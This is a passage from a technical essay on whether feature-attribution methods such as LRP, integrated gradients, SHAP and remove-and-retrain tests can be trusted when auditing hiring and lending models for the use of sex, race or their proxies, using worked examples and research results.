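So integrated gradients responds to the weights, and the problem is how people draw and read the maps. Sundararajan and Taly noted that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy.

### LRP and the last layers

Sixt and colleagues repeated the first test on two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images. Most methods that rewrite the backward pass, including LRP with the alpha-beta rule, gave nearly the same maps when the later layers were random, so their maps depend little on what those layers have learned. DeepLIFT was an exception, as was the simplest LRP rule, the epsilon rule without ε, which amounts to input times gradient in such networks.

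This happens because, with β = 0, every neuron passes its relevance down in positive shares only. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the one directly below it and 40% to the other. The table shows how one unit of relevance spreads down from each top neuron, which stand for the outputs "interview" and "reject".

| Layers passed | Starting from "interview" | Starting from "reject" |
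|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the maps for "interview" and "reject" are almost the same, because each layer takes an average and repeated averaging shrinks the difference. Sixt and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries converges to a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting point into the same pattern, multiplied by some number. Software usually rescales heat-maps before displaying them, so the number makes no visible difference.

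Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If each neuron passed on +1.5 and −0.5 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the two maps after three layers would be (4.5, −3.5) and (−3.5, 4.5). These are easy to tell apart, but the scores are also much larger than the single unit that went in. In practice, the few negative shares in the common setting α = 2, β = 1 did not prevent convergence. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Settings high enough to avoid it gave rather noisy maps.

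Sixt and colleagues also left the network intact and changed which output was explained. The affected methods produced almost the same map for a randomly chosen class as for the correct one, with an SSIM very close to 1, whereas the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On one photograph, LRP with β = 0 produced practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

Suppose the early layers of a hiring model detect the words "women's" and "captain", and the last layer sets how much each word raises or lowers the applicant's score. A heat-map that doesn't depend on the last layer would look the same whether it was explaining "interview" or "reject", and would not change if the employer removed the penalty on "women's" from that layer. It could show that the model had detected the word, but not that the word lowered the applicant's score.

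A partial remedy applies the simplest rule in the final layers and the alpha-beta rule in earlier layers. On VGG-16, this made the maps respond to random weights, though mostly by making whole regions stronger or weaker without changing the detail inside them. It did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. The weakness also appears in newer variants. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes an LRP method for VGG-16 that was little affected by random weights in the last three layers.

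*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favorably, as representing the input information that the network used rather than as scores. Even under that interpretation, they would not show an auditor whether a word counted for or against the model's prediction.

The proof does not extend to every version of LRP. AttnLRP, the version for transformers, mostly uses epsilon-type rules, which let negative relevance through, and Sixt and colleagues tested only image networks. An auditor who wants to use AttnLRP on a language model would have to run the test on that model, with the same rules as in the audit.

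### When the maps ought to look alike

Both tests assume that a good map should change a lot when the model does. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that whether this holds depends on the task. The digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and an accurate map for either network would highlight it.

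They therefore designed tasks on which the two maps should differ. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and one network was trained to identify the digit and another the shape. A third placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed all of these tests. For the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both.

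Yona and Greenfeld concluded that this test gave no reason to prefer one method to the other. They also worried that the test was too weak to be very useful, since almost any method might pass it on a suitable task. Their evidence is a set of example maps, without similarity scores. They also trained the networks on the new tasks, so the early layers may have learned to ignore the baboon, and a method that reflects only those layers could then pass. Their result shows that Guided Backprop's maps depend on the model to some extent, but not that they depend on the last layers.

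Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, went after the procedure itself. Several of them had helped to invent LRP. They started from a contradiction: Guided Backprop and several LRP variants did badly when the weights were randomized, yet clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the highlighted regions and measured how far the output fell. (That kind of test has troubles of its own, which the next section takes up.)

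One flaw they found is that random noise scores well. A method that returned random numbers would get close to the best possible SSIM score, because its maps would never resemble each other. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise.

The other flaw is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the model's behaviour in place. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, later layers can't either, whatever their weights. Neurons with large activations also tend to keep dominating the output. In the toy lender, an applicant might have an income of 40 (in thousands) and group membership of 1. If we draw both weights at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, income will contribute more to the score than group in about 98% of draws, because 40 is so much larger than 1. An accurate map would put income first for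 nearly all of these random models, so its similarity to the original map wouldn't mean it was faulty.

Skip connections, which carry information around a layer, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34 network, the network's output scores for its 1,000 classes remained strongly related to the originals, so a faithful explanation should have changed little. Transformers have skip connections around every attention and feed-forward block, so the same caution applies to language models.

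Binder and colleagues accepted that explanations should respond to the weights, but they rejected ranking methods by the amount of change and recommended the test only as a yes-or-no check. Even that result can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps from an image transformer before and after full randomization. For one attention-based method, the cosine similarity of the two maps was 1.000, which suggests total failure. But their rank correlation was −0.13, and they shared 14% of their top-ranked patches where chance would give 10%, which looks like a pass. Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two fixes. One averages out the noise, and the other avoids the choice of similarity measure by measuring how much more complex the explanation becomes after randomization.

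None of this explains away the alpha-beta rule's failure, because noise can only help a method pass, and Sixt and colleagues didn't change any weights when they compared the cat with the spaniel.

### Text classifiers and language models

Most of this evidence comes from images. Two studies from 2021 moved the tests to text and seem at first to contradict each other.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, trained BERT, an early transformer, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Integrated gradients had kept the picture's structure in their image experiments, but on text, randomizing the top layer was enough to bring the typical similarity to the original scores close to zero. They attribute this to adding up the signed scores over each word's vector, which let positive and negative scores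 cancel. A word vector also has no visible outline to show through. The experiment used only about ten sentences and ten random trials per layer.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, used the L2 norm instead, which discards signs. They worked with four transformers and four datasets, including Bios, where the task is to guess a person's profession from a biography. For each text, they listed the top-scoring quarter of the words for each model and measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random quarters would overlap by about 14%.

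They made two comparisons. One was between two trained models that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. The other was between a trained model and a copy with random weights in its classification layers. These are the average overlaps:

| Method | Two trained models, all datasets | Trained and random, all datasets | Two trained models, Bios | Trained and random, Bios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
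| Gradient | 68% | 69% | 76% | 71% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% | 76% | 68% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% | 60% | 46% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% | 72% | 32% |

By this measure, a trained model's gradients overlapped as much with those of a model that could no longer classify as with those of its twin. Only SHAP clearly distinguished the two. Some overlap is to be expected, because Zafar and colleagues left the language model beneath the classifier unchanged, and it may have held some of what the classifier had learned. Even so, which words have the largest gradients seems to depend heavily on the underlying language model and little on the layers that turn its output into a decision.

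The two trained models also raise a concern because they agreed on the vast majority of predictions but shared only 56% of the top words identified by integrated gradients. A rejected applicant could get a different explanation depending on which model the employer installed. Zafar and colleagues suggest that this may be because text is repetitive. If several words point to the same answer, two models can rely on different ones.

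On the model with random classification layers, deleting the top-scoring words changed the prediction sooner than deleting random words did. Zafar and colleagues also count this result as a failure, which seems too harsh. A random model's prediction still depends on its input, so a good method should be able to find the words that most affect that prediction.

*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found a similar problem in a language-model system that recommends items from a written profile of each user. Gradient scores seemed to show that the trained model concentrated on the user's preferences, but 11 of the 20 top-scoring terms came up again when the model had random starting weights. When the researchers shuffled the words in the profiles, the scores still correlated at 0.81 with the original ones, so they depended on which words were present and hardly at all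 on what the sentences meant. Editing a profile also didn't change what the system recommended, although someone who saw only the heat-map would have believed that it did.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found brain activity that matched the emotions in the pictures. Under the proposal, researchers would also run every analysis on randomized copies of the network and believe only the findings that stand out from the results on those copies. An auditor could compute the score for "women's" on a hundred randomized copies of the hiring model and see whether the real score falls outside their range. The paper calls this a low bar.

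### What an auditor can conclude

If a method gives nearly the same map for a trained model and a random one, on inputs that the two treat differently, the auditor should drop it, at least for that model and those settings. The same applies to a method that gives the same map for "interview" and "reject". This second check takes less work because it needs no random weights. The full weight test requires access to the model's internals. The label test also requires the training data and the means to retrain the model, which an outside auditor will rarely have.

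We learn much less from a pass than from a failure. Of the two lenders described earlier, one takes a point off for group (model A) and the other for postcode (model B). If a faulty method always swapped the two scores, then for an applicant with *a* = 1 and *z* = 1 it would report −1 on postcode under model A and −1 on group under model B. If the model were given random weights, say 0.7 on group and −0.2 on postcode, the method would report 0.7 on postcode and −0.2 on group. Its scores change exactly as the weights do, and the same would be true for a model trained on shuffled labels, so the method passes both tests. An auditor who relied on it would still wrongly clear model A's lender of penalising people for their group and accuse model B's.

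## Does removing the highlighted inputs remove what the model relied on?

A method that swapped the two lenders' attribution scores would pass the randomization tests, but a single deletion would reveal the error. Model A takes off a point for group, and the faulty method attributes that loss to the postcode. If the auditor changes the applicant's postcode from 1 to 0 and runs the model again, her score stays the same, so the postcode can't be why she lost the point.

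Deletion tests apply this idea to a whole ranking of inputs. The tester removes the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. If removing random inputs lowers the output at least as much, the highest-ranked inputs are probably not what the model relied on.

The lender's model is easy to test by deletion, because an applicant with postcode 0 is still an ordinary applicant. But removing the ten most important words from a résumé, or painting 90% of a photograph's pixels grey, produces an input unlike ordinary résumés or photographs. Most of the dispute about deletion tests is over how to deal with such inputs.

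### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined two deletion tests that researchers still use on language models. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

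Suppose a model gives a résumé a 0.80 probability of rejection, and an attribution method highlights "women's" and "sabbatical". Without those two words the probability is 0.50, and with only those two words it is 0.75. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the words, 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only them, 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

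Most attribution methods score every word, so the tester has to decide how many to remove. DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averaged the results. They also ran the tests on random scores for comparison. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, gradients 0.14 and random scores 0.06.

The benchmark also contains passages that people marked as the evidence for each answer, so it can measure plausibility separately. The film-review model's attention weights matched the human markings better than LIME's highlights did, but LIME scored better on both deletion tests. An auditor who chose the method whose highlights looked right would have chosen the less faithful one, at least by those tests.

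Both numbers describe the highlighted words as a group. If "sabbatical" accounted for the whole drop of 0.30, highlighting "women's" would be a mistake, but comprehensiveness would still be 0.30.

Redundant cues cause the opposite error. In the earlier example of a résumé with a women's rugby team and a women's college, either cue triggers the full penalty. An explanation that names only the rugby team gets a comprehensiveness of 0, because the college keeps the penalty in place when the team is removed. Its sufficiency is perfect, because the team alone triggers the penalty. Both results are correct, even though they are opposite ratings of the same highlight.

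### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the fall in accuracy in a deletion test comes from damaging the image, whichever pixels are removed. The image network ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour.

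They then trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way. These networks reached 63.53% accuracy, recovering about 63 of the 76 points that the original network lost. So the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to name the object.

The same thing can happen with résumés. Suppose a hiring model rejects any résumé that is nearly blank. If an auditor tests an explanation by keeping only the highlighted words, the model will reject what remains, whatever those words are. Every explanation of a rejection then gets an excellent sufficiency score, even one that highlights "the" and "of".

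Testers can reduce the damage by choosing a better replacement, but every choice distorts the test in its own way. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) gives two examples involving images. If the important pixels form an oval, pasting them onto plain grey may lead the network to report a balloon. Using a blurred version of the image instead of grey avoids that, but a network that is good at reading blurred images may still recognise what the tester meant to remove, which makes the removed pixels look less important than they were.

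Hama and colleagues point out that for tabular data, the reference can be another real record. A tester could change one applicant's record into another's, field by field, and watch how the score changes. The first and last records would then both belong to real people, but the mixtures in between may still be odd, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of experience.

They also showed that exact Shapley values don't always give the ranking with the best deletion score, because features can interact. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method was inaccurate in computing the quantity it was designed to compute.

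### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' answer to the damage problem was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further copies of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new models from scratch on each damaged training set.
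4. Measure their accuracy on the test set with the same kind of damage.
5. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

A good attribution should produce a larger fall than random removal, because it takes away the pixels that carry the information.

Hooker and colleagues showed why the third step, retraining, matters using an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed them, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

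They then ran ROAR on 18 attribution methods and three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They trained five networks for each condition because accuracy can vary slightly between training runs. The experiment used 540 damaged datasets, including those for a variant that keeps the top pixels and removes the rest. The table gives the accuracy (%) after removing the 90% of pixels ranked highest, so lower is better.

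| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradients | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random ranking of pixels, and worse than an edge detector that doesn't use the model. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse on Birdsnap. New networks trained without the 90% of pixels it ranked highest still reached 65.02% accuracy, almost the same as with intact pictures. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which start from the same noisy gradients as SmoothGrad, did far better than all the other methods.

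A method can do worse than random partly because its scores are signed. Gradients and integrated gradients give pixels positive and negative scores, so removing the highest scores first leaves the strongly negative ones for last. Those pixels also carry information, and the new network can learn from them. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) argues that Hooker and colleagues' comparison mixed signed methods with squared ones, which exaggerated the differences between them. The equivalent mistake with a résumé would be to delete the words that most favoured an interview first, and stop before reaching a word like "women's" that counted strongly against one.

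But the sign can't be the full explanation, because when Hooker and colleagues squared the scores without averaging over noisy copies, the three basic methods did only slightly better than random. They didn't know why averaging squared scores helped so much. They did notice that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the picture.

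### Blurring a heat-map improves its ROAR score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared removing random pixels with removing a single random rectangle of the same total area. Neither method uses any information about a model. On a set of bird photographs, networks retrained with 50% of the pixels removed reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a rectangle. At 90% removal, the figures were 62% and 5%. A large rectangle may cover the bird, whereas scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels.

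So ROAR gives better scores to maps with solid patches, whether or not the model relied on those patches. Song and colleagues then smoothed the heat-maps of real methods, either with a standard blur or by replacing each score with the highest one nearby. Neither operation uses the image or the model, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, neither can add information about the model to a map. Yet ROAR scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons after the blur and in 74 of 81 after the other filter. ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's confounds, had the same weakness, with improvements in 78 and 76 of 81.

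They also proved that the ROAR score can improve when the map loses all its information about the model. In their example, each input has two features, and the label is a copy of one of them. One map depends on what the model or method picks out as important, and it points to the copied feature half the time and the other feature half the time. Removing the feature it points to therefore leaves the label readable in half the cases. A fixed map that always points to the copied feature gets a better ROAR score, even though it is the same for every model.

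I think the blurring results are weaker evidence than the rectangle. Gradient maps are noisy, and smoothing a noisy measurement can make it more accurate without adding information, just as averaging repeated measurements can. Some of the 76 improvements may therefore have been real improvements in the ranking. This explanation can't apply to the rectangle, because it contains no information about the model.

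Among the unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. It is therefore unclear whether SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did best because they found the pixels that mattered or because they removed larger patches. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' smoothness alongside ROAR results rather than abandoning ROAR. Their experiments cover only images, and the findings may not apply to text such as résumés, because words don't relate to their neighbours in quite the way that pixels do.

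### Why ROAR can't audit a deployed model

Even without its bias towards solid patches, ROAR would have a more basic problem for an auditor. It judges a ranking by the accuracy of a new model, but the auditor is investigating the original one.

Suppose an employer had equal numbers of male and female applicants and interviewed 70% of the men and 30% of the women. Each applicant's file lists their sex and a code for their college. All the colleges are single-sex, so the code identifies an applicant's sex as reliably as the sex field does. Nothing else in the files predicts the employer's decisions. A vendor trains a model on these files, and the model uses the sex field and ignores the college code. It recommends all the men and rejects all the women, so it agrees with 70% of the past decisions.

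A faithful attribution ranks sex first. To check it with ROAR, the auditor deletes the sex field from every file and trains a new model. The new model learns from the college code instead, and its accuracy is still 70%. Deleting sex has lowered accuracy no more than deleting the applicant's file number would have. By ROAR's standard, the attribution is therefore no better than a random ranking, even though the deployed model would reverse its decision on any applicant whose sex field the auditor changed.

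The problem gets worse if the proxy is imperfect. If the college code matches the applicant's sex only 90% of the time, a model that relies on the code agrees with 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% of past decisions, compared with 70% for a model that relies on sex. Training doesn't always find the best available cue, so suppose that one vendor's model uses sex and another's uses the code.

| | Deployed model uses sex | Deployed model uses the college code |
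|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the deployed model | 70% | 66% |
| Delete sex and retrain | 66% | 66% |
| Delete the code and retrain | 70% | 70% |
| Change only sex in the deployed model | Decision flips | Nothing happens |
| Change only the code in the deployed model | Nothing happens | Decision flips |

The retrained models here use whichever cue is left. The two ROAR rows are the same in both columns. ROAR gives a better score to an attribution that highlights sex, because deleting sex hurts the retrained model's performance more, and the score would be the same for the vendor whose model never uses sex. Once the ranking has determined which field to delete, the result depends on the employer's records and what a new model can learn from them, not on the deployed model.

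Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained model is different from the original. They argued that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs very likely informed the original model too, and that if accuracy holds, the removed inputs may have been redundant with those that remain. That is reasonable for comparing methods across thousands of photographs. In a discrimination case, however, sex and its proxies normally carry redundant information, and the dispute may be over which of them the model used.

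### Recursive ROAR for text

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) tried to fix the redundancy problem. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model relies on "great", a faithful method highlights that word. But a model retrained with that word masked can use "liked" to reach the same answer, so the faithful method gets no credit.

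Their version, Recursive ROAR, computes the attribution again after each round of retraining. If the new model relies on "liked", the method highlights that word, the next round masks it as well, and accuracy should then fall. They summarised each result by taking the area between the method's accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, then expressing it as a percentage of the area that an ideal ranking would achieve. A score of zero means the method did no better than random masking.

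The researchers tested four methods on eight datasets, using an older recurrent network and the transformer RoBERTa. Three of the datasets show how unstable the ranking of methods was. These include SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and bAbI-3, which consists of short artificial stories with questions.

| Dataset | Recurrent, gradients | Recurrent, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradients | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
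|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients. It beat plain gradients in some cases and did worse than random in others. Madsen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so nobody can recommend one method in general. An auditor can't cite a good result on film reviews as evidence that the same method works on a résumé screener.

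Some of the low scores may come from the test itself, because masking can reveal the correct label. If a method masks "bad" in negative reviews but not in positive ones, the retrained model can learn that a review still containing "bad" is positive. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly at one point as more words were masked. This leak can make a method look less faithful than it is but, according to Madsen and colleagues, not more faithful.

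Recursive ROAR also can't show whether an explanation is right about the model being audited. In the earlier example, the employer's college code matches sex perfectly. A correct method removes sex first and then the code, while a method that wrongly blamed the code removes them in the opposite order. Accuracy falls to 50% once both are removed, so Recursive ROAR gives both methods the top score. Its inventors say that retraining makes it impossible to evaluate a specific model, and that they measure how faithful a method is for a model architecture.

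### Training the model to expect gaps

The alternative is to leave the deployed model unchanged during the test and make sure beforehand that it can handle inputs with gaps. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) did this with RoBERTa, which had been pretrained to fill in masked words. When they fine-tuned it for a classification task, they masked a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, in half of the training examples. They left the other half intact so that the model would still perform the task on complete text.

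Across 16 datasets, training with masks did not reduce accuracy on intact text, though it took up to about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed on artificial tasks. With every word masked, a sensible classifier should do at least as well as always guessing the most common answer. Models trained with masks did, but models with ordinary training did worse, which suggests that they were reacting to the masks themselves.

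When the model was prepared this way, occlusion was generally the most faithful method. On short film reviews, its signed version beat random masking by an area of 51.6 points, compared with 31.8 for integrated gradients, 12.2 for plain gradients and −3.7 for signed input times gradient. On an artificial question-answering task, occlusion and integrated gradients both scored about 40.

Occlusion had an advantage here because it scores words by masking them, and the test also works by masking words. Madsen and colleagues expected it to do best for that reason. This is less of a problem for an auditor who wants to know how the output changes when a word is missing, since a method that measures this directly should do well.

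*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) generalizes this point by setting two requirements for a faithful attribution. First, the scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the inputs (agreement). Second, the intervention must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training (validity). If training never replaced words with zero vectors or masks, the model's response to such a replacement shows how it extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs, and may not show how the word affected the output.

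By this standard, most deletion tests on ordinary language models are invalid, whatever their results. Guide Labs' own model, Steerling-8B, learned by reconstructing text with words masked out, so a masked word is a normal input for it. Its average benchmark score came within roughly 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs has an interest in concluding that other people's models can't be explained after training, but its argument about masks doesn't depend on Steerling-8B, and Hooker and colleagues' 0.5% figure is good evidence for it.

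Even when a model has been trained with masks, masking a word may not remove its influence, because the model has learned to guess what is missing. If an auditor masks "women's" in "captain of the women's rugby team" and the applicant attended a women's college, the model may infer the missing word and lower her score anyway. Masking also tests how the model scores her when the word is unknown, whereas the auditor probably wanted to know how it would score her if the word were "men's".

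A paired test addresses that question directly, and it also comes much closer to meeting the validity condition on any model. A hiring model needs no special training to process an ordinary phrase like "captain of the men's rugby team." The swap can still produce an odd résumé if other details suggest a different gender, but the result is much closer to real text than a résumé with a row of blanks.

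### Deletion tests on current language models

Researchers have continued to delete words from the inputs of language models that were never trained on text with missing words. Jantsch and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B this way by replacing word vectors with zeros. They measured the probability of the correct next word when only the words ranked highest by the attribution method were kept, then subtracted the probability when those words were removed. A higher score is better.

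| Method | Factual statements | Reading questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradients | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Input times gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Plain gradients did about as well as random on all three tasks. The gap between methods was widest on the reading questions, where the answer usually sits in one short phrase. Film reviews are more like hiring decisions, since evidence for the verdict can appear anywhere in the text, and on those even integrated gradients did only modestly better than random. Jantsch and colleagues invented the method that performed best, and the Guide Labs team considers zero vectors an invalid replacement for removed inputs.

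*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports a better result for attributions. Its rankings beat random ones on 91% of the outputs tested when the researchers deleted words in order of importance, and on 78% when they started with the words missing and put them back in order. Beating a random order is a low bar, and the paper's second result matters more for choosing a method. How closely the scores added up to the output was only weakly related to how well they did on the deletion tests, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.22. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that some evaluations nevertheless treat adding up to the output as a measure of faithfulness. A vendor's assurance that its scores sum to the applicant's rating is therefore weak evidence that the scores are faithful.

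"Soft" tests are meant to reduce the damage from deletion by making it partial. The tester keeps each word's vector with a probability equal to the word's attribution score, so high-scoring words usually survive. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with larger scores leaves the model more text to work with, so it can look more faithful even when its ranking of the words is no better. Suppose two methods rank four words in the same order, but one gives them scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and the other gives them half as much. The test keeps two words on average for the first method and one for the second.

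Their correction rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. With this correction, no method consistently outperformed the others on the sufficiency version of the test on Llama and Mistral models, but their own method did well on the comprehensiveness version.

In text generation, the model's memory is another source of redundancy. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the sentences that seemed to support a statement in a generated biography, then checked whether the new output still implied the statement. Removal had a limited effect for every method, because the model could write something plausible from what it had learned in training. Similarly, a model writing a hiring summary may still describe the applicant as a woman after every mention of a women's college is deleted,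 because it could infer this from her first name.

Readers also need to check whether high or low scores are better, because papers use the same metric names differently. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good in DeYoung and colleagues' paper, but the reverse is true in the biography study.

### What the benchmarks leave out

None of ERASER's seven datasets involves judging or ranking people. They cover the results of medical trials, yes-or-no questions about encyclopedia passages, film reviews, fact-checking, reading comprehension, common-sense questions and whether one sentence follows from another. Newer tests on language models use mostly similar tasks. Jantsch and colleagues used facts, reading questions and film reviews, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) used facts, multi-step questions and mathematics. *Probabilistic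 Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) ran four faithfulness tests on six models, but with only seven prompts.

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang and colleagues studied hate-speech detection, a value-laden task, and found that an explanation method's faithfulness scores did not predict how well it detected biased predictions.

For example, suppose a model gives an applicant a 60% chance of an interview. Removing her five strongest skills lowers this to 20%, while changing "women's" to "men's" instead raises it from 60% to 65%. A method that ranks those skills at the top gets a comprehensiveness of 0.40 for the interview output. It gets the same 0.40 whether it gives "women's" the correct negative score or a score of zero, because the test removes only the five skills. Deletion tests favor methods that find the words with large effects, so they can miss a method's failure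 to find a small illegal effect like this one.

An auditor would do better to apply the agreement requirement to the sensitive tokens alone. The auditor would record the method's score for "women's" on a few hundred résumés, make the swap in each one, rerun the deployed model, and check whether the scores predict the changes in its output. If they do, the auditor has some reason to trust the method for that model and that word. However, the swaps are themselves paired tests, so they already measure the word's effect on those résumés directly.

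## Can the scores separate use of race or sex from use of a proxy?

Protected attributes and their proxies tend to occur together, so it is hard for an auditor to tell which of them a model used. A proxy can be a single input, such as a postcode, but *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) also describes complex proxies, which are sets of features that together are linked to the attribute.

Two theorems limit how well attributions can separate use of race or sex from use of a proxy, one on what a score implies about a single model and the other on how rankings change when a developer retrains.

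### The same score for opposite treatment

Suppose part of a hiring score depends on age alone. Let x be the applicant's age, scaled so that 0 means 20 years old and 1 means 60. The model might use either of these formulas:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both f and g give 0 points at age 20 and 1 point at age 60. If the baseline is a 20-year-old and the scores have to add up to the change in output, age must get a score of 1 for a 60-year-old under either formula. But f keeps rising with age, while g peaks at 50 and then falls. At 64 (x = 1.1), f gives 1.1 points and g gives 0.88. A 60-year-old applicant therefore gets the same heat-map from both models, even though getting older would raise her points under f and lower them under g.

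Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general for methods with two properties:

- Completeness: as with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

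Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties the theorem requires. The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary over an interval around the applicant's value, and that part of the baseline lies outside the range the auditor is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models includes models that are piecewise linear outside that range, as ordinary ReLU networks can be.

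For any way a model might respond to small changes in the feature, and any number, some model in the class responds that way and has that number as the feature's score. The proof keeps the function unchanged near the applicant and changes it further away until the feature gets the chosen score. For instance, if x is age rescaled so that 20 becomes 0 and 60 becomes 1, then 4x − 4x² is 0 at both ages. Age therefore gets a score of 0 for the 60-year-old, although the model's output would be one point higher for a 40-year-old.

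Bilodeau and colleagues applied this to spurious features, meaning features that affect an output but should not. Suppose an auditor flags a model whenever the score for age exceeds some threshold. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of flagging a model that uses age, and its specificity is its lowest chance of clearing a model that doesn't. An auditor who ignored the scores and flagged 30% of models at random would have a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%, for a total of 100%. Under the theorem's assumptions, no rule based only on these scores can guarantee a higher total.

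This is a worst-case result, and training might seldom produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For simple formulas of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a bell curve, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the model's response 25% to 50% of the time.

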